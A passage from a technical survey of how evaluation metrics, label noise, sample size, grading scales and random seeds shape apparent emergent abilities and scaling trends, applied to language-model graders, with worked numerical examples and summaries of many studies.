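Wei and colleagues had already found in 2022 that models can improve while their scores stay flat. On six BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA scored near chance up to about 27 billion parameters, but its loss on the correct answers fell over that range. They still called the abilities emergent because they could not predict from the falling loss at what model size the scores would rise.

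They also tested whether partial credit would remove the jumps. On three tasks with written answers, they used metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with a reference text. Performance still jumped at the same scale under every metric. Schaeffer and colleagues reasonably reply that BLEU and ROUGE are also sharp metrics. In their simulations, a small rise in the error rate per token caused a large drop in both scores, so partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. This reply doesn't cover every case, since *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also reports jumps under the Brier score.

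Another objection is that the smooth curves, though real, may not matter. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but neither is useful, and any rule for giving them partial credit would be arbitrary. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the best metric depends on what people want. They recommend continuous metrics to people who want to forecast how larger models will perform.

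Wei's objection applies to graders when the verdict alone determines what happens next. If a verdict decides which of two answers earns a reward in training, a wrong verdict does the same damage whether the grader gave the right answer a probability of 0.49 or 0.01. But users can also average scores, as Wang and colleagues did, or send uncertain cases to a person. A grader that has moved from 0.01 to 0.49 is then more useful, even though its accuracy is unchanged.

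In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak (2023) compares the dispute to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete jumps steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Measuring the height explains the sharp rise, but many real tasks have no obvious equivalent of height. A long argument fails if one step fails, and people may not know how to divide a task into steps until someone has solved it. A grader checking a proof faces the same problem, because missing one error can reverse the verdict.

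### Turning a smooth curve into a forecast

A metric that looks smooth after the fact is useful for planning only if it can predict the score people care about. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict when a metric will show a sudden improvement, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable. Wei wrote that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

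In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled a very large number of answers from small models so that they could measure even a tiny chance of success. They found consistent improvement that ordinary tests were too coarse to detect. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly instead of using a substitute metric. It reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in training computation when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed.

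*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to pretraining loss, and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or rose suddenly. The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in one study but not in another that used fewer answer choices, among other differences. A smooth curve for one grading task is therefore weak evidence about another, or even about the same task in a different format.

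*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the best forecasts so far. Its method makes a hard test gradually easier, for example by showing the model the first part of a worked solution. Small models that score zero on the original test then score above zero, and their accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. The paper fits one S-shaped curve relating accuracy to both model size and help, then sets the help to zero to predict how a larger model will do on the original test.

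On three hard tests, this cut the median error from 21 percentage points with an ordinary scaling law to 4.3. On a set of mathematical word problems, a version in which a stronger model influenced each token predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points, using only models trained with at most 10²⁰. The ordinary law's prediction was 13 points too low. These results largely answer Wei's doubt for problems of this kind. But van Adrichem and colleagues tested models on solving problems, not on grading, and the simplest forms of their method need a worked solution for every question.

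### Why probability on the wrong answer matters

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they also depend on the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the problem through the calculation of a score, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score followed the amount of computation used to train it.

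The calculation starts with the log probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. Turning it into an ordinary probability leaves the ranking of the models unchanged. The next step ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

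$$p_{\text{options}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct}) + \sum p(\text{wrong})}$$

After this step, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the result into a Brier score made little further difference, and converting it into accuracy weakened the correlation again.

Multiple-choice accuracy depends on how a model spreads probability across the wrong options, as well as on the probability it gives the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly, but if it all goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. These differences don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct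 one.

The Brier score uses the rescaled probabilities, so it can't recover the information lost in rescaling. Switching to it removed the jumps from LaMDA's results in 2023, but a curve without jumps can still be hard to predict.

The right and wrong options often become more probable together. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) tracked models' performance on 18 BIG-Bench tasks during training. At first the probabilities of both kinds of option rose, and accuracy improved when they began to diverge. Wei and colleagues saw something similar on three classification tasks, where the average log probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together until about the scale at which performance rose. Models may therefore learn mostly what an answer looks like at first, and learn which answer is right only later.

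The same thing can happen with a two-way verdict. In this invented example, a grader must reply "A" or "B", and "A" is correct.

| Grader | Probability of "A" | Probability of "B" | Loss on "A" | Share of "A" after rescaling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.91 | 0.40 | Wrong |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.42 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Right |

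The small grader puts most of its probability on words other than the verdict letters, perhaps the start of an explanation. The medium grader has learned to reply with a letter, so its loss on the correct verdict is far lower, but it is hardly better at judging. The verdict changes between the medium and large graders, where the loss falls by much less. Someone who tracked only the loss would think that judging improved most between the small and medium graders. To see how close the verdict was to changing, they would need the probabilities of both letters on each pair.

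With two-way verdicts, there is only one wrong option, so a rescaled share above one half for the right option always means a correct verdict. The four-option example can't arise unless the grader may also declare a tie. But rescaling still weakens the link with training computation. Schaeffer and colleagues report similar patterns on all twelve benchmarks, including PIQA and WinoGrande, which offer only two options.

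They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for each question, to predict when the correct option will overtake it. This might work, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. However, among questions where the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers left the forecasting to future work.

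## What common grading metrics do to a steady improvement

Studies of graders usually report other metrics besides plain accuracy, such as both-order accuracy, agreement on a whole rubric, correct rankings of systems, and kappa. Like exact match, each of these depends on a simpler quantity in a way that can make a steady gain look sudden, front-loaded or absent. In the invented examples below, a grader improves in regular steps, and each metric is calculated at every step.

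### Both-order accuracy

Both-order accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the grader is right in both orders. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls this "consistent accuracy".

Suppose a grader estimates how much better the right answer is than the wrong one. Across many pairs, this margin is normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation 1. Position bias adds 1 to the margin when the right answer comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, and the grader is right if the resulting margin is above zero. Its accuracy is then Φ(*m* + 1) in the easy order and Φ(*m* − 1) in the hard one, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If it gets a pair right in the hard order, it also gets it right in the easy one, so its both-order accuracy is Φ(*m* − 1).

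| Mean margin *m* | Average accuracy in one order | Both-order accuracy | Position flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The same improvement raises one measure by 42 points and the other by 68. A stronger position bias also changes the shape of the curve. With a bias of 3, both-order accuracy at margins of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would be 0.00, 0.02, 0.16, 0.50 and 0.84, so the first step would add only 2 points, while the third and fourth would each add 34. Some small graders do have strong position biases. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), the 0.8B and 2B versions of Qwen3.5 chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time when comparing particular attributes of two answers.

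Both-order accuracy has no single chance level. A grader that guesses at random in each order scores 25%, one that always picks the first answer scores zero, and one that always picks the longer answer scores 50% if length is unrelated to quality. The grader in the top row of the table can't tell good answers from bad, but it scores 0.16, below the 0.25 for random guessing, because its position bias makes it flip more often. A low score may come from a lack of skill, a strong position bias or both. Since a flipped pair is right in exactly one order, both-order accuracy equals average accuracy minus half the flip rate if there are no ties, so a grader can raise it just by becoming less sensitive to order.

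*J1* (2025) reports both measures for graders trained by reinforcement learning. On pairs of answers with checkable labels, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was right about 54% of the time with the answers in either order, but it judged only 30% of pairs correctly in both orders. A 70-billion-parameter Llama trained as a grader scored about 73% and 61%. The gap between the models is about 18 points on the first measure and 31 on the second, though neither gap isolates the effect of size because the training also differed. When the small model scored each answer separately, its both-order accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, even though ties counted as errors.

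Mixing the measures can make one test look harder than another. The main comparison in *J1* gives the small Llama 54.7% on those pairs and 32.3% on JudgeBench, but the first figure uses one order of the answers, while the second requires a correct verdict in both orders. The model's JudgeBench score averaged over single orders was 55%, almost the same as its score on those pairs.

Stable verdicts are still often wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four graders were right on 60% to 69% of the JudgeBench pairs where swapping the answers left the verdict unchanged. On pairs where the verdict flipped, they were right 47% to 51% of the time, close to the expected 50%, since one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Some flips are random. Two graders in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) changed about 3% to 8% of their verdicts when rerun with the answers in the same order.

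### Rubrics that require every item to be right

Many benchmarks give a system credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion in the rubric. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) writes this rule as a product:

$$R = \prod_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

Each *v_k* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't, so failing a single criterion makes the whole score zero. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from documents they have just been given, uses this rule with an average of 16.6 criteria per task.

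Suppose a grader judges each criterion correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. It gets all ten verdicts on an answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy on one criterion | All ten verdicts right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 |

The first ten points of improvement in per-criterion accuracy add 24 points to the result, and the next eight add 47. The arithmetic is the same as for exact match over several tokens, with criteria in place of tokens.

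Real graders fall within this range. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) tested 18 models on single criteria. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that the grader passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% and OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 85.6%. If those were ordinary accuracies with independent errors, the two models would get ten verdicts in a row right 58% and 21% of the time, and the 9-point gap would become 37 points. Accuracy can be much lower on difficult criteria. On the hard subset of *RubricEval* (2026), GPT-4o judged only 56% correctly.

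But independence is a strong assumption. With an average accuracy of 0.90, the share of answers with all ten verdicts correct could range from zero, if every answer had exactly one error, to 0.90, if all the errors fell on the same tenth of the answers. When Peng and colleagues asked graders to check four or five criteria of a coding task in one call, every grader they tried became less accurate, often by more than ten points. A study that changes the number of criteria per call may therefore change both *p* and how the errors cluster.

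The direction of the errors matters too. A strict grader that fails 10% of the criteria an answer meets, but never passes one it doesn't meet, has a balanced accuracy of 95%. So does a lenient grader that passes 10% of the criteria an answer doesn't meet but never fails one it does. If an answer must meet ten criteria to pass, the strict grader passes only 35% of the answers that meet them all. The lenient grader passes all of those, along with 10% of the answers that miss a single criterion. Peng and colleagues saw both tendencies among leading models. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps.

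This makes some reported accuracies hard to interpret. *CL-bench* reports that its grader was more than 90% accurate in a check of 100 solutions. An accuracy of 90% on whole solutions would be reassuring. But if the grader were 90% accurate on each criterion, with independent errors, it would pass a solution that met all of an average task's criteria only about 17% of the time. The difference could matter a great deal, since the best model on the benchmark solved 23.7% of the tasks.

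The rule also distorts the scores of the systems being graded. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching GPT-5.4 to its reasoning mode raised the share of criteria it met from 59.9% to 76.6%, a relative increase of 28%, and the share of tasks it completed from 14.7% to 26.5%, a relative increase of 80%. Anyone comparing graders by the scores they award needs to know which measure a study reports.

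### Judging single answers and ranking systems

Conjunctions punish item errors, but rankings average them away. Suppose system A gives the better answer in 60% of comparisons with system B. If the grader has accuracy *a* on each comparison, whichever system deserves to win, the expected share of verdicts in A's favour is

$$0.6a + 0.4(1-a) = 0.4 + 0.2a$$

A grader ranks the two systems correctly as long as most of its verdicts favor the better one. The table gives the approximate probability of a correct ranking for different numbers of comparisons.

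| Accuracy on one comparison | Expected share for A | 100 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.51 | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 66% | 90% | over 99% |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 79% | 99% | over 99% |

With 1,000 comparisons, a grader that is wrong 30% of the time ranks the systems almost perfectly. Raising its accuracy from 70% to 90% would barely change the ranking, but it would greatly affect a student whose essay it marked or a model trained on its verdicts. A study that scored graders only by their rankings could therefore find a plateau while their accuracy was still rising. The ranking also doesn't show how much the grader shrinks the gap between systems. In this table, A's true share of 60% appears as 54% at best.

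Ranking is easier still when the systems differ greatly in quality. In *JudgeArena* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B graded Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, and the scores it gave rose with model size on most benchmarks. This is good evidence that one fixed grader can rank systems of very unequal quality, but it doesn't show much about how accurately the grader judges a single pair or ranks two systems of nearly equal quality.

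The calculation fails if the grader makes different errors on different systems. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a system with true accuracy *θ* will receive an average score of

$$\theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

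Suppose A is right 60% of the time and B 50%, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers from either. It rejects 90% of A's wrong answers but only half of B's, perhaps because B writes more convincingly. A then scores 0.58 and B scores 0.70. More comparisons would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Fiedler found such differences in practice. He summarised each grader by Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a grader that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A standard correction for grader error divides by *J*, so a small *J* magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. When Fiedler measured those rates on one model's answers and applied them to both models, one corrected comparison in biology showed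 a negative difference with high confidence, although the true difference was positive.

### Cohen's kappa and its weighted version

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed rate of agreement, and *p_e* is the rate expected if each rater used each label equally often as they actually did, but independently of the other rater. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

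Peng and colleagues had two groups of people label every item in their test. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the items, with a kappa of 0.808. This implies that chance would have produced 50% agreement, since (0.904 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.808. If both groups had passed 90% of the items, chance would have produced 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), and the same 90.4% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.47.

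When each of two labels makes up half the cases and the grader uses them equally, kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1. A steady gain in accuracy is therefore also steady in kappa, but looks twice as large. This may not hold when one label is more common than the other. Suppose 90% of answers deserve to pass. The smallest grader passes everything, and each larger one catches another 30% of the failures without rejecting any good answers.

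| Failures caught | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 60% | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Nearly half of the improvement in kappa comes in the first step, with diminishing returns after that. The smallest grader already scores well on accuracy, although it does nothing. The share of failures caught describes the progress best.

Ordinary kappa treats a score of 4 instead of 5 as no better than a score of 1 instead of 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which is common in essay scoring, penalises each error by the square of its size:

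$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(K-1)^2}$$

*O_ij* is the share of answers to which one rater gives score *i* and the other gives score *j*, *E_ij* is the share expected by chance, and *K* is the number of possible scores. In a hypothetical example, three graders score answers from 1 to 5, and each matches the human score 60% of the time. The humans and the graders all use the five scores equally often.

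| Size of every error | Exact matches | Ordinary kappa | Quadratic-weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 60% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 points | 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 point | 60% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Of the three graders, the third is clearly the best, but the first two measures give them all the same score. Weighted kappa can also make a grader look better than it is. Here it is 0.90 for a grader that misses the exact score on two answers in five, which would be a poor result if a single point decided whether a student passed.

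Correlation is an even less strict measure, because a grader that scores every answer one point too low still correlates perfectly with the human scores. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore screened 54 graders in two stages, first by their correlation with human scores and then by comparing their kappa with the kappa between human raters. Of the 54, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those reached the top tier in the second stage.

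### Wrong labels

So far the labels themselves have been correct. If a share *e* of the labels on two-way comparisons is wrong, and the grader's errors are independent of the label errors, a grader with true accuracy *a* will have a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)a$$

With 20% wrong labels, the measured accuracy is 0.2 + 0.6*a*, where *a* is the grader's true accuracy. If true accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95, measured accuracy rises from 0.68 to 0.77. The grader makes three quarters fewer errors, but its score goes up by only 9 points, and even a perfect grader would score 0.80. Because the formula is linear, label noise of this kind can't turn steady progress into a jump, but it can make progress too small to detect.

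A researcher who knows the share of wrong labels, *e*, can recover the true accuracy by subtracting *e* from the measured accuracy and dividing by 1 − 2*e*. When 20% of the labels are wrong, this correction also makes the sampling error two thirds larger. Having two people label the same items gives a rough estimate of *e*. The two groups in Peng's study disagreed on 9.6% of the items. If they were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was wrong about 5% of the time. Peng and colleagues then rechecked every disagreement, so the final labels probably contain fewer errors.

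Errors that graders share with the labels are more troublesome because they can make a real improvement look like a decline. In the extreme case, a grader with a true accuracy of 80% makes exactly the same mistakes as the labels and scores 100%, while a perfect grader scores only 80%. Shared errors could arise if the labellers and the weaker grader both preferred longer answers.

Shared errors are a particular risk when graders help create the labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models check 600 answers to very hard questions against a key, under six combinations of prompt and reasoning effort. If at least 90% of the 60 resulting graders agreed on a verdict, that verdict was used as the correct label. This settled 553 of the 600 items, and people labeled the other 47. The graders were 96.5% accurate on average, but a mistake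 that nearly all of them made would have counted as correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that this weakens their results on accuracy.

### What a test of 400 pairs can show

Schaeffer and colleagues define the resolution of a test as one divided by the number of items. For 400 pairs, that is a quarter of a percentage point. Sampling error is a much tighter limit, since a score of *a* on *n* pairs has a standard error of

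$$\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$$

At an accuracy of 0.70 with 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.3 points, so a 95% interval extends about 4.5 points either way. Yang and colleagues report intervals of about this width on LLMBar, which has 419 pairs. Their smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3%, with an interval from 41.6% to 51.1%, so it may have performed at the chance level of 50%.

Comparing two graders on the same pairs is more precise. McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used, ignores the pairs that both graders get right or both get wrong, because those don't show which grader is better. Suppose exactly one grader is right on 80 of the 400 pairs. If the graders were equally good, each would be expected to be right on about 40 of these. A split of 50 to 30, a difference of 5 percentage points in accuracy, is just enough to be significant at the usual 5% level.

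A study that makes many comparisons needs a stricter standard, because some differences will look significant by chance. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models and applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.003. Meeting that threshold in the example takes a split of 54 to 26, a difference of 7 points.

If a family of graders truly gained 4 points at each of four steps, probably none of the steps would be significant under this standard, even though the total gain of 16 points would be unmistakable. A series of non-significant steps is therefore weak evidence of a plateau. Also comparing the smallest and largest models, or fitting a trend through all of them, is a better test.

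Detecting small gains requires far larger tests. If exactly one of two graders is right on a fifth of the pairs, a test needs about 4,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Wrong labels raise that number further, because if 20% of the labels are wrong, the measured difference shrinks to 1.2 points on average.

### How the grading scale changes agreement with people

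Graders that give scores, rather than choosing between answers, need a scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of scale affects agreement with people. Twelve graduate students and six language models each scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The tasks included judging the similarity of sentences, the toxicity of statements and the quality of summaries. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so in principle they could have given equivalent scores on all three.

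Li and colleagues measured agreement by the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters and random error. Unlike ordinary correlation, the ICC falls when one rater is consistently more generous than another. The table gives the agreement between the students' average score and the models' average, then the results for the best and worst individual models on the 0–5 scale.

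| Scale | All six models | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.816 | 0.596 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.760 | 0.592 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.810 | 0.643 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale gives the best agreement overall, but the evidence is fairly weak. They report no confidence intervals, and by a standard approximation the 95% interval around 0.853 with 150 items runs from about 0.80 to 0.89. The ranking is also odd, because the 0–10 scale came last even though it is finer than 0–5 and coarser than 0–100. On individual benchmarks, 0–10 was best on MT-Bench and 0–100 was best on sentence similarity, though each benchmark contributed only 25 items.

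The choice of grading scale also changed the measured advantage of a stronger model. GPT-4o led Mistral 7B by 0.22 on the 0–5 scale but by 0.17 on the other two. These models come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but the grading scale could also change the measured gap between smaller and larger models in the same family.

Pooling the benchmarks had a larger effect than changing the scale. On the 0–5 scale, the models' average scores had a reliability of 0.944 across all the items, but only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on summaries. The ICC rises when the items vary more in quality, even if the raters are no more precise. If raters' errors have a variance of 1, items whose true scores have a variance of 1 give an ICC of 0.5, and items whose true scores have a variance of 9 give 0.9. A grader can therefore appear to improve when a researcher adds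 some very good and very bad answers to the test.

Later evidence favours finer scales. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten newer models, all of which reason before answering, rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on four scales. They converted every score to a 1–7 scale to compare it with human ratings. The average error per item was 0.44 points with the 0–1 and 0–100 scales, and 0.55 with the 1–7 and −3 to 3 scales. Changing the scale alone could shift a grader's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of the effect on toxicity came from the −3 to 3 scale, probably because graders took zero to mean "neutral" rather than the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic.

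The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff didn't test a 0–5 scale, and they asked for whole numbers on every scale except 0–1. Their results do show that changing the scale can change how graders rank. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale. All the graders agreed closely with people on sentiment, so small changes in agreement were enough to reorder them. A comparison of graders of different sizes would be more convincing if it gave the same order on at least two scales.

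## Sudden changes that remain under continuous metrics

The choice of metric explains many sudden improvements, but not all. Some abilities still appear abruptly when researchers measure the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers. The experiments that show this didn't test graders, but if grading skill behaves the same way, results from small graders could mislead people about large ones under any metric.

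### A threshold in pre-training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted performance against pre-training loss instead of model size. Pre-training loss is the average loss on the text a model learns from. A small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large one trained briefly, so loss is a better measure than size of how much a model has learned.

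They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested these models, and many checkpoints (copies saved during training), on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores rose from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose gradually.

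The threshold remained when Du and colleagues used continuous metrics on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the correct option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score started improving earlier, but this was misleading because a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at answering the questions. The score is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities given to the options, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on "A" scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, though neither uses the question. The models' Brier score dropped below 0.75 only after the loss fell below the threshold.

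Du and colleagues suspect that something similar happened when Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored LaMDA and the jumps disappeared. They estimate that only the largest model did better than uniform guessing on those tasks, so the smaller ones had not improved at picking the right answer. This estimate depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer's team scaled the Brier score.

They propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. To connect this with size, they use a scaling law for a fixed number of training tokens:

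$$L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$$

*L_∞* is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach with that many tokens, and *N₀* and *α* are fitted constants. If the ability appears when loss falls below *η*, the model needs at least this many parameters:

$$N \geq N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

More training data lowers *L_∞* and therefore the size at which the ability appears. The experimental results are consistent with this. Models with 6 billion parameters stayed near chance on the four hard datasets when trained on up to 250 billion tokens, but a model of the same size trained on 3 trillion tokens passed the threshold.

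This is good evidence that some thresholds are real, but some of the jumps might have other causes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found a jump on MMLU that remained under the Brier score, but it largely disappeared once the models had been trained on multiple-choice questions. The threshold at a loss of 2.2 might therefore partly reflect when models learn the format. GSM8K isn't multiple-choice, but Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match, which can create a jump by itself. Scores on RACE, a reading test with similar multiple-choice prompts, rose from the start, which counts against the format explanation. Du and colleagues think MMLU behaves differently because it is harder.

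### Different outcomes at the same size

Scaling studies usually train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds that differed only in random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. At some sizes, the models split into a group that could do the task and a group that couldn't, with few in between.

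In one task, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size. As size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs that scored above 20% also rose gradually, apart from a sharp change between two and three layers. The runs still fell into two groups under a continuous metric, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer.

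An invented example shows how this could affect a comparison of graders. A successful grader judges 90% of pairs correctly, a failed one guesses, and larger models succeed more often.

| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Average accuracy over many runs | 54% | 62% | 74% | 86% |
| Accuracy in one possible set of single runs | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

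With one run at each size, there is a 71% chance of seeing a single jump from 50% to 90%, at a size that depends partly on luck. There is also a 25% chance that at least one model will do far worse than a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues saw such reversals on a counting task, where average accuracy fell over some ranges of size even though the average among successful runs kept rising. Developers usually release only one model of each size, so we can't tell from comparing graders of different sizes how much of the pattern is due to luck.

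A model must still be a minimum size to learn the task. Models with one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Someone who trained only one model at each size could therefore greatly overestimate the minimum.

The evidence from real language models is narrower. Pre-training a model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU practice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, 80 copies of the 0.5B model split into a group near 0% accuracy and a group at or above chance (25%). The copies of the 1.5B model consistently scored around chance or better. The split also appeared in the 0.5B model's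 loss on MMLU, but not in its loss on ordinary text.

However, the models near 0% were failing to give valid answers. The split was mainly between models that had learned the multiple-choice format and models that hadn't, and it disappeared when questions made up more than 20% of the mixture.

### What changes inside a model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the internal change that accompanies a new ability. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. For each model, they found the first checkpoint where the most probable next token was correct. One prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, so the correct next token was 9. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned this,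 but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the time varied between seeds.

The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so the jump doesn't come from scoring answers as right or wrong. Several attention heads, the parts of the network that control how much each token draws on the tokens before it, changed at the same time. Before the jump, these heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and another on the token to be copied.

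To test whether these changes caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of only the 16 heads with the largest effect from the checkpoint just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the gain in probability, so the rest of what the model needed was already in place. But the experiment brought the ability forward by only one checkpoint, at most 1,000 training steps, and the researchers had chosen the heads by their effect on the same prompt.

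These results come from models with fewer than a billion parameters and from simple tasks, such as copying a sequence, continuing a numbered list and working out which person in a sentence received something. The main analysis also used only one prompt per task. When the researchers tried several prompts for the copying task, the jumps came at different times, so averaging over the prompts would smooth them out. In the 410-million-parameter models, two prompts shared only about 23% of the important heads, compared with 5% expected by chance.

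A sudden change during training doesn't always produce a sudden change across model sizes. Suppose an ability takes 200,000 training steps to appear in a small model, 150,000 in a medium one and 100,000 in a large one. If the developer stops training all three at 143,000 steps, as Pythia's developers did, only the large model has the ability, and it seems to depend on size. After 220,000 steps, all three would have it. When the time of the jump also varies between seeds, the share of models that have the ability by the end of training rises gradually with size. Baherwani and colleagues think this explains the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found. If we compare model sizes only at the end of training, we can't tell whether a small grader at chance level lacks the capacity to judge or only needed more training.

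### How many small jumps can make a smooth curve

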